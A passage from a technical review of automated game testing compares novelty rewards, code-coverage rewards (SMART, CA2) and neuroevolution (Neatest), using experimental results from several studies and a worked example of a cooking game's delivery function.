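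This is fairly good evidence that rewarding novelty reduces the narrowing, since it comes from the trained policy rather than from accidents of early training. However, the study was exploratory and used five levels of a game built for research, and its reward and coverage measure both concerned doors and buttons. A later paper from the same group, *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025), reports that several agents together achieved higher coverage than a single agent on three criteria, and in less time. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the team as two cooperating agents.

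Exploring everything can waste effort when the tester cares about one part of the game. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, another team with members at Electronic Arts, combined curiosity with recordings of people playing the game as its designers intended. Their reward was

R = α × curiosity + (1 − α) × similarity to the recordings + reward for reaching the goal

The system draws α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each game and shows it to the agent. At α = 0 the agent imitates the recordings, and at α = 1 it looks for a completely different way to the goal. The values between make it explore near the intended route. Sestini and colleagues trained ten agents for each of four goal areas that were hard to reach, with six recordings per area, on a map much like the one that Gordillo and colleagues had used:

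| Reward | Distinct states, in millions | Bugs found | Bugs flagged for designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and recordings, α varied | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and recordings, α fixed at 0.5 | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Recordings only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Agents trained on curiosity alone visited 25% more states than the varied mixture but found three fewer bugs. The difference in the last column is larger. When an agent jumps over a wall, the curiosity reward contains no information about whether the designers wanted players to use the gate. The recordings supply that information, so after training the system can flag successful routes that look unlike the recorded ones. One flagged route used a glitch that allowed endless jumps, which the agent had learned to exploit.

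The experiment suits the method because only bugs around the four chosen goals counted. Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can miss bugs far from the recordings and that each area needs its own experiment.

Commercial deployment has been more cautious. Gillberg and colleagues cite the exploration studies as inspiration and aim for state coverage, but they rewarded their agents in *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space* for reaching waypoints. An existing system of scripted bots chose the waypoints and the learned policy only controlled flying or floating between them, so the scripts determined how much of the map the tests covered. The team could train 250 agents at once in *Battlefield 2042* but only seven in *Dead Space*, a single-player game, so exploration with 320 agents would be difficult there. They conclude that learning agents can work in production, with difficulty,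 but report no coverage figures.

### New states without new code

The coverage figures in these studies do not measure the same thing:

| Study | What earned reward | What counted as covered |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Winning and exploring | Game states |
| Bergdahl and colleagues | Progress towards the tester's goals | Places on the map |
| Gordillo and colleagues | Rarely visited positions | Points at least five metres apart |
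| Liu and colleagues | Unfamiliar screenshots | Map cells that the player entered |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Unfamiliar sets of doors and buttons, and the goal | Door and button conditions, and the links between them |
| Sestini and colleagues | Unfamiliar positions and movements, similarity to recordings, and the goal | Distinct points in space |

The choice of unit greatly affects coverage figures. Gordillo and colleagues estimated that their map held 25,000 points, while Sestini and colleagues counted up to 2.39 million states on a map of nearly the same size. Liu and colleagues divided each map into K × K × K cells, so doubling K produces eight times as many cells and lowers the coverage percentage for the same set of games.

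None of the rewards in the table depends on which code ran. Walking across a map changes the agent's position at every step, but the game runs the same movement, collision and drawing functions each time. About two thirds of the *Crafter* functions that Adaikkappan and colleagues tracked run at every step, so an agent covers them on its first move.

Adaikkappan and colleagues conclude that state coverage "fails to guarantee meaningful code coverage", because the functions called also depend on the action. This is a sound argument that an agent could reach new states and still miss code. But none of their agents had a novelty reward, so the study doesn't show how much code such an agent would miss in practice.

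The `deliver_dish` function shows why the missing code is likely to include error handling. Suppose the chef has already made a correct delivery, and the tester chooses between counting positions and counting a fuller state that also includes the held item, the pots and the open orders:

| What the chef does for the first time | New position? | New fuller state? | New branch outcome in `deliver_dish`? |
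|---|---|---|---|
| Walks behind the freezer | yes | yes | no |
| Tries to deliver without a plate | no | no | yes |
| Tries to deliver the wrong dish | no | no | yes |
| Delivers the right dish too late | no | yes | yes |

When the game rejects a delivery, the rejection code runs, but the chef is still at the counter with the same dish, so the state hasn't changed. Much error handling works this way, because its purpose is to stop a bad action from changing anything. An agent rewarded for reaching new states therefore gets nothing for the attempt, even though it was a useful test.

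Defining the state differently can fix some of these cases. If the game shows a message such as "needs a plate", an agent that sees screenshots may earn a curiosity reward for it. Adding the clock to the state does not help, because every second would then count as new and standing still would earn as much reward as anything else. The tester could count pairs of states and actions, so that trying to deliver an unplated dish counts as new the first time. The agents of Sestini and colleagues have ten actions, so there would be up to ten times as many things to count. Counting pairs would still miss the late delivery if the state left out both the clock and the orders, because the position, dish and action are the same as in an on-time delivery.

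An agent that reaches new game states often runs new code too. For example, the functions that control a boss fight run only if the player reaches the boss, and an agent that explores is more likely to get there than one that repeats the opening level. How much of the gap remains has to be measured by experiment, and Mu and colleagues included an agent with a novelty reward in their tests of SMART.

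### Faults that code coverage can miss

Novelty rewards have advantages that code coverage lacks. Liu and colleagues' agent needs only the screen image, so an outside company can use it to test a game without access to the source code. Other novelty methods read positions from the game's internals, but they don't need probes in the code, so they avoid the slowdown that Gauk and colleagues measured.

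Agents rewarded for reaching new positions also find faults that are not in the code. A missing collision box, the invisible shape that makes a wall solid, is a fault in the map. The collision function still works at every other wall, and a test that has bumped into one wall and walked through one doorway may already have run all of its branches. Code coverage would then give an agent no reason to try the broken wall, but an agent that counts positions would be rewarded for going through it, because every position beyond it is new. Gordillo and colleagues removed one such box on purpose, and their agents went through the hole and out of the game area.

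Exploring agents can also detect some of these faults without understanding the game. Gordillo and colleagues let the tester draw a boundary around the playable area and saved the route whenever an agent crossed it at a new place. They also counted how many games ended at each point, since an unusually high number suggested that agents were getting stuck there. These counts revealed all the traps the team had planted and one unintended gap between platforms. They also flagged a pit that the designers had built as a trap, so a person still had to check the results.

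Some of the faults surprised the team. In an early version of the map, agents became wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. Others climbed a wall at one corner and reached a platform that players were supposed to reach only by elevator. The team fixed this by adjusting the wall's slope.

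## What happens when newly executed code is part of the reward?

Rewarding an agent for running new code can close most of the coverage gap, but the best result so far also needed rewards that taught the agent to play. In tests of Mu and colleagues' SMART system, agents given both kinds of reward ran at least 94% of the changed branches in two games, while agents rewarded for new code alone did no better than random play. In CA2, Adaikkappan and colleagues instead made one function at a time the agent's goal and trained the agent on recordings of people playing.

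### From a code change to a list of targets

SMART, short for Structural Mapping for Augmented Reinforcement Testing, tests one game update at a time. The first four of its five stages turn the update's source code into rewards before the agent starts to play.

SMART first compares the abstract syntax trees of the old and new code. These trees represent a program's structure and ignore its layout, so the comparison doesn't pick up changes in spacing, as a plain text comparison would. In such a tree, an "if" statement is a node with its condition and the code for each outcome attached. The comparison produces lists of changed lines and changed branches, and Mu and colleagues call the entries on both lists structural anchors. If an update added the lateness check to `deliver_dish`, the lists would gain two lines (the check itself and the line that closes the order) and two branch outcomes.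 An on-time delivery would cover the check and one outcome, and only a late delivery would cover the other two anchors.

A large language model then reads the differences and breaks the new quest into steps. In one example, the update added a quest to make an onion pizza, and the model listed seven steps, including chopping a tomato, baking the pizza without burning it and delivering it on a plate.

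In the third stage, the model writes rules that the game can check automatically, using only variables that the game exposes. For example, putting the raw pizza in the oven earns 20 points, baking it without burning it earns another 25, and delivering it earns 200. Under these rules, a chef who bakes and plates the pizza but never delivers it earns at least 205 points, whereas a reward for finishing the quest would give that chef nothing.

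The fourth stage links each anchor to the steps in which it matters. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, traces function calls and data to find the changed code that each step could reach. The language model then removes irrelevant links. For example, the oven's code is linked to the baking step, and the code that decides what a plate can hold is linked to both assembling the pizza and adding the onion. Mu and colleagues argue that without these links an agent may keep interacting with the oven before it has any dough.

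### A one-time bonus for each piece of code

In the fifth stage, SMART trains the agent and keeps two records. One tracks the agent's progress through the steps of the quest and resets with every game. The other lists the anchors covered in any game so far and is kept throughout training. At each time step, the agent receives a reward if it has just completed the current step of the quest. It also receives a fixed bonus for each anchor it has run that is not yet on the list, and SMART then adds those anchors to the list.

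Suppose that all of `deliver_dish` is new. Its eight lines and six branch outcomes make 14 anchors, and a series of deliveries would earn these bonuses:

| Delivery, in this order | Lines run for the first time | Outcomes taken for the first time | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct and on time again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No plate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong dish | 1 | 1 | 2 |
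| Correct but late | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After one successful delivery, the only bonuses left are for deliveries that go wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based REST API Testing with Multi-Coverage* (2024) describes a similar, earlier tool for testing web services, which gives its agent a coverage reward only when a request runs new code. Unlike SMART, whose bonus stays the same size throughout, this tool doubles the reward once coverage starts to level off, because new code is then harder to reach.

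A one-time bonus is hard to learn from because the agent cannot see which bonuses remain. The chef's first attempt to deliver an unplated dish earns two bonuses and every later attempt earns none, yet the situation looks the same to the agent. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) studied this problem for novelty rewards, including one given only on the first visit to a state. They added the record of past visits to the agent's input, and their agents explored better with the record than without it, even though the input became much larger.

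SMART does not show its policy the list of covered anchors. Mu and colleagues rely instead on the quest rewards, which stay the same from game to game, and on keeping the code bonus small enough not to outweigh them. They write that once the usual route has no bonuses left, the agent has an incentive to try something else. However, the agent discovers each bonus only by earning it, and can't earn it again, so the bonus cannot steer it towards a particular error branch. The bonus can reinforce whatever the agent was doing when it reached new code, which helps if the same behaviour leads to more unexecuted code nearby.

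### The *Overcooked* and *Minecraft* experiments

Mu and colleagues tested SMART on an open-source version of *Overcooked* and on a *Minecraft* environment in which the agent chooses commands such as "mine" or "craft" and software carries out the individual moves. They wrote an update for each game themselves. The *Overcooked* update added dough and an oven, with 21 new quests, about 200 changed lines and around 100 changed branches. The *Minecraft* update added gold items, with 20 quests, about 180 changed lines and around 100 changed branches.

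Agents had up to 100,000 time steps to learn each *Overcooked* quest and up to a million for each *Minecraft* quest. *Minecraft* games could last 500 steps instead of 300, but the reward for finishing and the penalty per step were the same as in *Overcooked*. In both games, each intermediate reward was worth between 10 and 50 points. The agents differed in what earned reward:

| What earned reward | *Overcooked*: changed branches run | *Overcooked*: success rate | *Minecraft*: changed branches run | *Minecraft*: success rate |
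|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 35% | 6% | 19% | 0% |
| Finishing the quest | 58% | 65% | 51% | 70% |
| Finishing the quest, and new states | 55% | 62% | 51% | 69% |
| Each step of the quest | 61% | 96% | 52% | 97% |
| New code | 28% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Finishing the quest, and new code | 30% | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Each step of the quest, and new code (full SMART) | 98% | 98% | 94% | 98% |

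The agents rewarded for each step of the quest provide the clearest evidence that agents stick to the happy path. They left 39% of the changed branches in *Overcooked* and 48% in *Minecraft* unexecuted. Lack of skill cannot explain much of this, because they finished almost every quest. The full system executed nearly all of the code they missed, so that code was reachable. The agents rewarded only for finishing had similar coverage, but they also failed about a third of the time, so some of the code they missed may have belonged to quests they never learned.

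These percentages depend on how Mu and colleagues wrote the updates. Another team's update might contain much less code off the main route. The results also do not show how much of the missing code was error handling and how much was for harmless alternatives, such as using a different tool or ingredient.

Adding the code bonus to the step rewards raised branch coverage by 37 percentage points in *Overcooked* and 42 in *Minecraft*, without lowering the success rate. More varied behaviour may explain part of this gain, but it cannot explain all of it. Mu and colleagues measured the variety of three-action sequences, which the bonus raised from about 21 to 29 in *Overcooked* but only from 21 to 22 in *Minecraft*, where branch coverage rose from 52% to 94%. Random play had by far the most variety in both games, but very low coverage.

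### Why code reward alone failed

An agent rewarded only for executing new code gets too little rewarded practice. In *Overcooked*, 100,000 steps amount to about 333 full-length games, and the learning algorithm updates the policy every 2,048 steps, or roughly every seven games. The first time the chef chops a tomato, the new-code bonuses affect the next update. After that, chopping earns nothing, so the agent has no incentive to improve at it. A reward for completing the chopping step is available in every game, so the agent can practise until it chops reliably.

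This matters because the later code runs only after a long chain of actions. Suppose a chef has a one-in-four chance of completing each of the pizza quest's seven steps by luck, once any earlier steps are done. By luck alone, the chef would complete four steps about once in 256 games and all seven once in 16,384. In 333 games, the agent would therefore get about halfway. A chef who has learned the first four steps needs luck only for the fifth.

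Once the easy bonuses are gone, an unfinished game returns about −9.5 whatever the chef does, so the reward gives almost no signal for training. Training on it may even make testing worse. Agents rewarded only for new code used a much narrower range of action sequences than random play, with a variety score of 11 against 63, and they ran slightly fewer changed branches in both games. They seem to have kept repeating behavior that earned bonuses early on.

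Mu and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reach deep code without the steps supplied by the language model. Their experiment supports this for a bonus that disappears after the agent receives it once. A code bonus that faded slowly, which none of the SMART variants had, might do better because it would give the agent time to practise. The novelty reward that Gordillo and colleagues used, for example, lasted until the 500th visit to a place.

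A similar problem arises when language models write tests for ordinary software. In *Planning to Explore*, Amayuelas, Laakom and colleagues (2026) use the term "corridor" for a series of setup steps that add no coverage of their own. For instance, a test of a web framework may have to create and configure an application before any of the interesting code can run. In one module of Flask, three simpler strategies stayed at two branches through all 24 test runs, while a strategy that planned several tests together reached 182. One of the three simpler strategies asked the model to choose the test most likely to run new code. Across 93 modules, with Gemini 3 Flash, that strategy averaged 42 branches, while choosing randomly among the same kind of tests averaged 43.

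The successful strategy averaged 72 branches. It showed the model which branches earlier tests had reached, asked for three different plans, and chose between them by estimating how much new code each would run now and make reachable later. When Amayuelas and colleagues ignored the estimate of later gains, average coverage fell only from 71.1 to 68.6 branches. Asking for varied plans raised the average from 49 to 68.

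Giving a bonus only the first time code runs creates stretches of a game with no reward. For example, the chef must make a pizza before burning it, but all the code for making pizzas may already have run by then. Making another pizza then earns no code bonus, so an agent without step rewards has no reason to repeat those steps.

### Weak comparisons

The novelty reward in these experiments was too small to be a fair test. Mu and colleagues describe it as a curiosity module based on prediction errors, but the formula in their settings is a count bonus, 0.01/√N(s). The agent earns 0.01 for reaching a state it has never seen and loses 0.1 for the step that took it there. Even 300 new states would earn only 3 points, compared with 200 for the quest. The bonus could have some influence before the agent's first success, when little else distinguishes one playthrough from another, and agents with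 the bonus did visit 17% more states in *Overcooked* than agents without it. But both groups had almost the same incentives and got almost the same results. It is still unknown how much changed code an agent would reach with a properly sized novelty reward.

Agents can visit more states without running more of the changed code. In both games, the full SMART agents visited about 13% fewer states than the agents with the novelty bonus but ran far more of the changed branches.

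The link between code and quest steps may not have affected the reward at all, although Mu and colleagues present it as essential. The training loop printed in their paper gives the bonus for any anchor not yet on the list, without checking whether the anchor belongs to the current quest step. The loop also doesn't take the links from the fourth stage as input. The program they ran may differ from the printed version, but if it doesn't, the full system's reward was step rewards plus a bonus for any new code.

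The study's other agents can't establish whether the links help. The variant meant to test them rewarded finishing the quest and added a bonus for running any changed code, so it lacked both the links and the step rewards. Its failure could come from losing either. Comparing the full system with an agent that had step rewards and unlinked bonuses would isolate the effect of the links.

That variant's failure is also hard to explain. Agents rewarded for finishing the quest succeeded 65% of the time in *Overcooked* and 70% in *Minecraft*. Adding one-time code bonuses to the same reward cut success to 5% and 0%. Mu and colleagues attribute this to how rare the final reward is, but the agents without code bonuses had the same rare reward and usually learned the quests.

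Earlier work on exploration suggests two possible explanations. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an exploration bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and, if it persists, can pull the agent away from the best policy. SMART's bonuses do not persist, since an update with about 300 anchors can produce only about 300 of them. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that an agent's value estimates may still include a bonus after it has gone, so the agent could waste time returning to places that once earned it a reward. But the *Minecraft* agents had nearly 500 policy updates to correct their estimates, and they did no better. A very large bonus might have pushed the agents into bad habits early on, or the programs might have differed in some other way. Mu and colleagues do not report the size of the bonus,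 which makes this difficult to check.

A smaller problem is that it is unclear which games the reported average lengths include. Agents rewarded for finishing took 45 steps on average in *Overcooked*, although 35% of their games failed. If every failed game had run to the 300-step limit, the failures alone would have brought the average to at least 105. Either the average leaves out failures or many failed games ended early. The full system averaged 55 steps, and Mu and colleagues attribute the extra length to useful exploration. But detours earn no extra reward once the bonuses run out, so a fully trained policy should have stopped making them, and the figure may include games from training.

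The most important omission from Mu and colleagues' evaluation is bugs. They measured code coverage, states, variety of actions, success and game length, but planted no faults and reported finding none. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that SMART can steer an agent towards changed code but still needs a checked oracle to decide whether an outcome is a fault. It recommends comparing such methods by the faults and behaviours they expose with the same testing budget. This was feasible, because the developers of SAGE, another testing system, used predefined bug triggers in *Minecraft* and a version of *Overcooked*.

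### Shallow code and code that takes patience

Mu and colleagues warn that an agent could "game" the combined reward by running many shallow pieces of code for the bonuses while neglecting the quest. They also say testers may have to rebalance the rewards for each update, which would make the system less automatic.

The one-time rule limits this problem because an agent can collect each bonus only once, whereas it can collect the quest rewards again in every game. Counting lines creates a more lasting bias. Running a block of fifty new lines without decisions earns fifty bonuses for one action, while each failed delivery in `deliver_dish` earns two. The reward is therefore largest where there is the most code, which is not necessarily where faults are most likely.

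An agent could also exploit the step rewards. In the language model's rules for the onion pizza, the chef earns a point for being within two tiles of the dough, and this rule is marked as repeatable. If the game gave that point at every step, standing by the dough would earn 0.9 points a step after the penalty. Without discounting, the best plan would be to stand there for most of the game and deliver the pizza at the last moment. The printed training loop avoids this by rewarding each step of the quest only once per game. The model was also instructed to make each reward trigger only once, but its dough rule breaks that instruction, so a tester would need to check the rules before using them.

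SMART left a small part of the changed code untested. Mu and colleagues found that some of this code guarded against stacking ingredients in an illegal order or using the oven after a long idle wait. They add that deliberately waiting for a timeout would take the agent too far from its task.

The late delivery in `deliver_dish` shows how much reward an agent can lose by waiting like this. Suppose the order expires at step 200 and a late delivery ends the game without the quest reward. Leaving the step rewards aside, the chef gives up about 134 points of discounted return compared with an ordinary delivery at step 45. Discounting also reduces the two bonuses to about 14% of their value by then. To make up for the loss, each bonus would have to be about 490 points, more than twice the quest reward. Mu and colleagues suggest leaving code like this to fuzzing or to symbolic execution, which works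 out mathematically what inputs would make a given branch run.

SMART also depends on the language model interpreting the update correctly. If the model mistakes a refactored function for a new feature, it may write rewards for a feature that does not exist. Because the first stage compares source code, it cannot detect changes to 3D models or to menu layouts kept in separate files.

### Making one function the goal

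CA2, short for Code-Aware Agent, avoids the problem of a disappearing bonus by keeping the goal fixed for the whole game. A tester names a function, and the agent tries to make it run. The tester covers more code by naming different functions in other games, so the tester, not the agent, keeps track of what remains to be covered.

Adaikkappan and colleagues trained their agents entirely on recorded human play, because running a commercial game with code tracking for millions of practice steps would be slow. They recorded 300 games of *Crafter* (about 100,000 steps) and 200 games of a simpler robot game made with the Godot engine (about 20,000 steps). In the simplest version of training, the system picks a moment in a recording and a function that ran later in the same game. With that function as the goal, the agent is trained to predict the player's next action from that moment. With enough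 examples, it learns which actions tend to lead to which functions running.

The best version used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. At each step it received the goal and a short history of game states, actions and call stacks. A single action in *Crafter* typically triggers 100 to 200 function calls, so the system needed a compact way to represent them. Representing each function as a list of numbers and adding the lists together did not help. In *Crafter*, agents using this method reached the target in 47.6% of games, slightly less often than agents that saw no call stack. The improvement came from adding an attention layer, which lets the network use information about how the functions relate to one another.

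Adaikkappan and colleagues gave each target function ten test games and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. These are the results for the best version, with and without the call stack:

| | *Crafter*, without | *Crafter*, with | Godot game, without | Godot game, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent reached the target function | 48.8% | 56.5% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Average return in the game | 4.90 | 5.12 | 13.12 | 16.15 |
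| Function coverage over all test games | 93.0% | 96.9% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

The call stack helped modestly. If the coverage percentages refer to the functions that could serve as targets, the gain is about four functions out of 94 in *Crafter* and two out of 24 in the Godot game. The difference in return in *Crafter* is well within the variation between runs. With two simpler learning methods, the call stack made almost no difference to return or coverage in the Godot game, and a few figures fell slightly. Adaikkappan and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent across all measures.

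A longer history had a larger effect in the Godot game. Without the call stack, lengthening the history from 5 steps to 15 raised the success rate from 27% to 41%. Adding the call stack to the longest history raised it by another six percentage points.

The recordings limit which functions the agent can learn to reach. If nobody burned an onion while recording, the training data contain no example of how to make the burning code run. The agent might still trigger that code by chance during a test, but it has not learned to look for it. CA2 is therefore better suited to repeatedly checking functions that testers have already reached than to finding code that everyone has missed. If an update added new functions, testers would need to make new recordings, or the agent would have to reach those functions by chance.

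Functions are also coarse targets. CA2 would count reaching `deliver_dish` as a success whether the chef tries to deliver a dish without a plate or delivers the right dish on time, even though the attempt without a plate might leave five of the six branch outcomes untested. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* makes the same point about rare branches and particular combinations of inputs. CA2's reported results, like SMART's, don't include a count of bugs.

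### What it costs to watch the code

In their discussion of limitations, Adaikkappan and colleagues name the "high computational cost" of collecting call stacks and function coverage in complex games as a key obstacle. In an appendix, however, they report that tracking added less than 5–8% to the time per step in both of their games, which they call negligible.

The two statements can both be true, because the low figure comes from research games with at most a few hundred tracked functions. In the far larger commercial games that Gauk and colleagues tested, even probes that recorded only functions slowed play severely. Using the call stack also takes more memory. CA2 needed about 13.6 GB at its peak, while the version without the call stack needed about 4 GB.

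Mu and colleagues write that SMART's probes add minimal overhead, but they give no measurement. Computing their reward requires recording which lines and branches ran, and line-level probes were the kind that made automated tests fail in the commercial games. SMART has one advantage because it only has to monitor code that an update changed, and the same restriction kept the slowdown small for Gauk and colleagues. Adaikkappan and colleagues also propose tracking only the functions that developers select, which would give the agent a shorter call stack to learn from.

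## Does an agent have to play well to reach the code?

An agent has to play well to reach code that runs only after a player overcomes a challenge, such as the code for a second level or a victory screen. But in the small games that researchers have studied, much of the code doesn't depend on winning, and an agent that wins reliably can still leave more than a quarter of the branches unexecuted. The best evidence comes from Neatest, a test generator for games written in Scratch, a block-based programming language for beginners. Neatest trains each agent to reach a chosen statement or branch in the game's code, with no reward for winning. Its developers count wins separately, so their results show both skill and coverage.

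### Aiming at one branch

*Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2022) describes Neatest, which uses neuroevolution to improve neural networks by selection. Neatest starts with a population of small networks, lets each one play the game, and scores how close it came to the target. The best networks become the parents of the next generation. Their offspring combine the parents' connections, with random changes that can include new neurons.

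Neatest picks each target from code just beyond what earlier networks have reached, and it fills most of the new population with altered copies of those networks. In *FruitCatching*, the player moves a bowl to catch falling apples and wins by dropping none for 30 seconds. A network that can catch one apple is a better starting point for reaching the victory code than a random network.

The score measures how far a run was from the target. van Cuyck, Feldmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution*, give the version that later work uses:

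f = AL + BD/(BD + 1)

AL is the approach level, the number of decisions on the way to the target that the run never reached. BD is the branch distance, how far the condition at the last decision was from the outcome required to reach the target. A lower score is better, and 0 means the run reached the target. Because BD/(BD + 1) is always less than 1, a run that gets one decision further always scores better than one that stopped sooner, however close the shorter run came to passing its last decision. The original 2022 formula also doubled the approach level and added a term for runs that stop partway through a sequence of blocks.

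Suppose the target is the late delivery in `deliver_dish`, and the order expires at step 200. A yes-or-no condition has a branch distance of 1 until it has the right outcome, while for the clock the distance is the number of steps left:

| Delivery | AL | BD | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plate | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong dish | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correct, at step 45 | 0 | 155 | 0.994 |
| Correct, at step 190 | 0 | 10 | 0.909 |
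| Correct, at step 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A SMART agent that waits for the timeout gives up the quest reward, but in this example every extra step of waiting improves the score. This assumes that the tool can read the time left. If it can read only whether the clock has expired, every correct delivery before step 200 scores 0.5, so the search does not favor the chef who waits.

In the SMART experiments, agents rewarded only for new code did no better than random play. Neatest also trains its networks only to reach code, yet many of them learn to win. Several differences probably help. Neatest keeps the same target while the networks are getting closer to it, scores near misses higher than distant ones, and passes on what earlier networks learned to those for later targets. The games are also small, averaging 118 statements in the 2022 experiment.

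Neatest can target either statements or branches. *Enhancing NeuroEvolution-Based Game Testing* (Sohail, Jilani and Butt, 2025) compared the two in 25 games and found that targeting branches raised average branch coverage from 84.3% to 86.3%. The difference was small partly because many conditions in these games come in opposing pairs. For example, an apple lands either in the bowl or on the ground, so a search for the statements that handle each event also covers most of the branches. Higher branch coverage does not by itself show that targeting branches finds more faults.

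### Ten successes in a row

Most of these games contain random events, so a network that reaches its target once may just have been lucky. Neatest therefore replays the game with different random events and counts the target as covered only if the network reaches it in all ten runs. A network that succeeds in half its games has about a 0.1% chance of passing, compared with 35% for one that succeeds in 90% of its games and 90% for one that succeeds in 99%.

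This check makes skill matter more than it does in an ordinary coverage count. SMART counts a branch that an agent ran once by accident, but Neatest does not. When Feldmeier and Fraser later reran some of their finished tests and counted all the code that ran, without requiring ten successes, average coverage of *OceanCleanup* was 98.5%, compared with 78.6% under the strict rule. Neatest's figures therefore show how much code a test suite reaches reliably, which can be well below the amount it runs at least once.

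Some of the extra effort is justified because the networks can react to what happens in the game. Feldmeier and Fraser also recorded the inputs that successful networks had sent and replayed those fixed sequences with new random events. The recordings lost about eight percentage points of coverage on average, while the networks lost almost nothing overall. In *BrainGame*, the recordings' coverage fell from 100% to 24%.

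### Wins compared with coverage

Random inputs cover much of a small game's code. In the 2022 experiment, they reliably reached 89.1% of the statements, while Neatest reached 94.6% after 23 hours of search. Neatest also reached the code that marks a win in 20 of 30 repetitions on average, compared with five for random inputs. Neatest therefore won four times as often, but its coverage was only 5.5 percentage points higher. In *FallingStars*, random inputs covered 97.8% of the statements without winning once.

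Branches are harder to cover than statements, and Feldmeier, Schmelz and Fraser (2025), in *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games*, measured them in 20 games. They left out games that Neatest could finish within an hour, gave each search two hours, and repeated it 30 times. A repetition counted as a win if the search produced a network that reliably reached the winning code, which the researchers had identified by hand. These are some of the results for the original Neatest:

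| Game | Repetitions won, out of 30 | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *FinalFight* | 30 | 98.2% |
| *EndlessRunner* | 30 | 71.8% |
| *Dragons* | 28 | 84.2% |
| *FallingStars* | 16 | 52.7% |
| *Frogger* | 2 | 88.7% |
| *DessertRally* | 0 | 95.6% |
| *PokeClicker* | 0 | 17.5% |

Across all 20 games, the correlation between wins and coverage is about 0.2. Without *PokeClicker*, an outlier with 378 branches, it drops to 0.07.

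Neatest learned to win *EndlessRunner* every time, but on average it left about 14 of the game's 50 branches uncovered. Sohail and colleagues report that the game has "if" blocks nested four or five deep, and a player can evidently win without passing through all of them. Neatest never won *DessertRally* but missed fewer than five of its 104 branches. Feldmeier and Fraser had earlier blamed the lack of wins on a time limit for each game that was too short to finish the race, so the networks may have driven well.

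Each game's developer decided how much code runs only after a win, which weakens comparisons between games. A fairer test compares agents of different skill on the same game.

### Searching for many branches at once

The original Neatest works on one target at a time, so it can spend much of its search on a branch that no network can reach. It also gives a network no credit for progress toward other targets, such as when the target is a door and the network happens to walk close to a coin, which brings it near the code that handles the coin.

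Feldmeier and colleagues switched to many-objective search, which scores every network on all the uncovered branches currently within reach. In their best version, based on the MOSA algorithm, the network closest to each uncovered branch gets priority for the next generation. The remaining places go first to networks for which no other network does at least as well on every branch and better on at least one. Once a network passes the ten-run check for a branch, it joins the test suite and the search stops targeting that branch.

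With the same two hours, average branch coverage rose from 75.88% to 81.33%. The new search needed only eight minutes to reach the average that the old one reached in two hours. Average wins rose less, from 10.4 to 12.2 out of 30. The effect varied widely from game to game, as these five examples show:

| Game | Wins, one target at a time | Wins, many targets | Coverage, one target at a time | Coverage, many targets |
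|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FallingStars* | 16 | 30 | 52.7% | 94.4% |
| *WhackAMole* | 9 | 29 | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| *CreateYourWorld* | 3 | 3 | 56.7% | 71.7% |
| *CityDefender* | 0 | 0 | 55.0% | 67.7% |
| *CatchTheDots* | 20 | 8 | 89.7% | 87.3% |

Wins and coverage rose together in *FallingStars* and *WhackAMole*, but better play probably explains only part of the gain. Random inputs had covered nearly all the statements in *FallingStars* without winning, so most of its code can be reached without a win. The old search seems to have got stuck on hard targets and spent too little time on easy ones, and fixing this would raise coverage even if the networks played no better. *CreateYourWorld* and *CityDefender* gained 15 and 13 percentage points without any extra wins.

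The many-objective search did worse in *CatchTheDots*, where networks often reach branches by accident but have difficulty reaching them consistently. Each accidental hit can trigger another ten-run check. These replays took so much time that the many-objective search tried an average of 585 networks per repetition across the 20 games, compared with 1,373 for the original search. Feldmeier and colleagues add that concentrating on one target helps when most of the remaining branches depend on winning, as in *HackAttack*. The many-objective search won that game 10 times instead of 16, though coverage fell by only half a percentage point.

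### Gameplay goals instead of code targets

Van Cuyck and colleagues evaluated networks without using the game's code. A tester writes a small model of the game as a chain of situations, such as "has started" followed by "has scored 30 points", and Neatest trains networks to reach each one. The formula is the same, but the approach level counts the situations that the network has not reached, and the branch distance measures how far it is from the next one. For a score target, the distance is the number of points still missing.

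They first tried simple goals in 13 games, usually a single target such as surviving for 30 seconds or scoring a point. Branch coverage averaged 80.1%, compared with 85.2% when Neatest targeted code. Coverage was higher with the goals in five games, lower in six and the same in two.

They then wrote more detailed models for eight of the games, adding intermediate targets. In some models they also added conditions that ended a game early if the network was failing. These are the average branch coverage figures for those games:

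| Game | Code targets | Simple goal | Detailed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CatchTheDots* | 62.7% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| *CreateYourWorld* | 56.2% | 73.7% | 79.3% |
| *FruitCatcher* | 71.7% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| *Dodgeball* | 89.2% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| *WhackAMole* | 79.3% | 37.0% | 80.6% |
| *FlappyParrot* | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| *Dragons* | 95.2% | 65.2% | 93.2% |
| *SpaceOdyssey* | 98.6% | 77.7% | 89.4% |
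| Average | 81.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |

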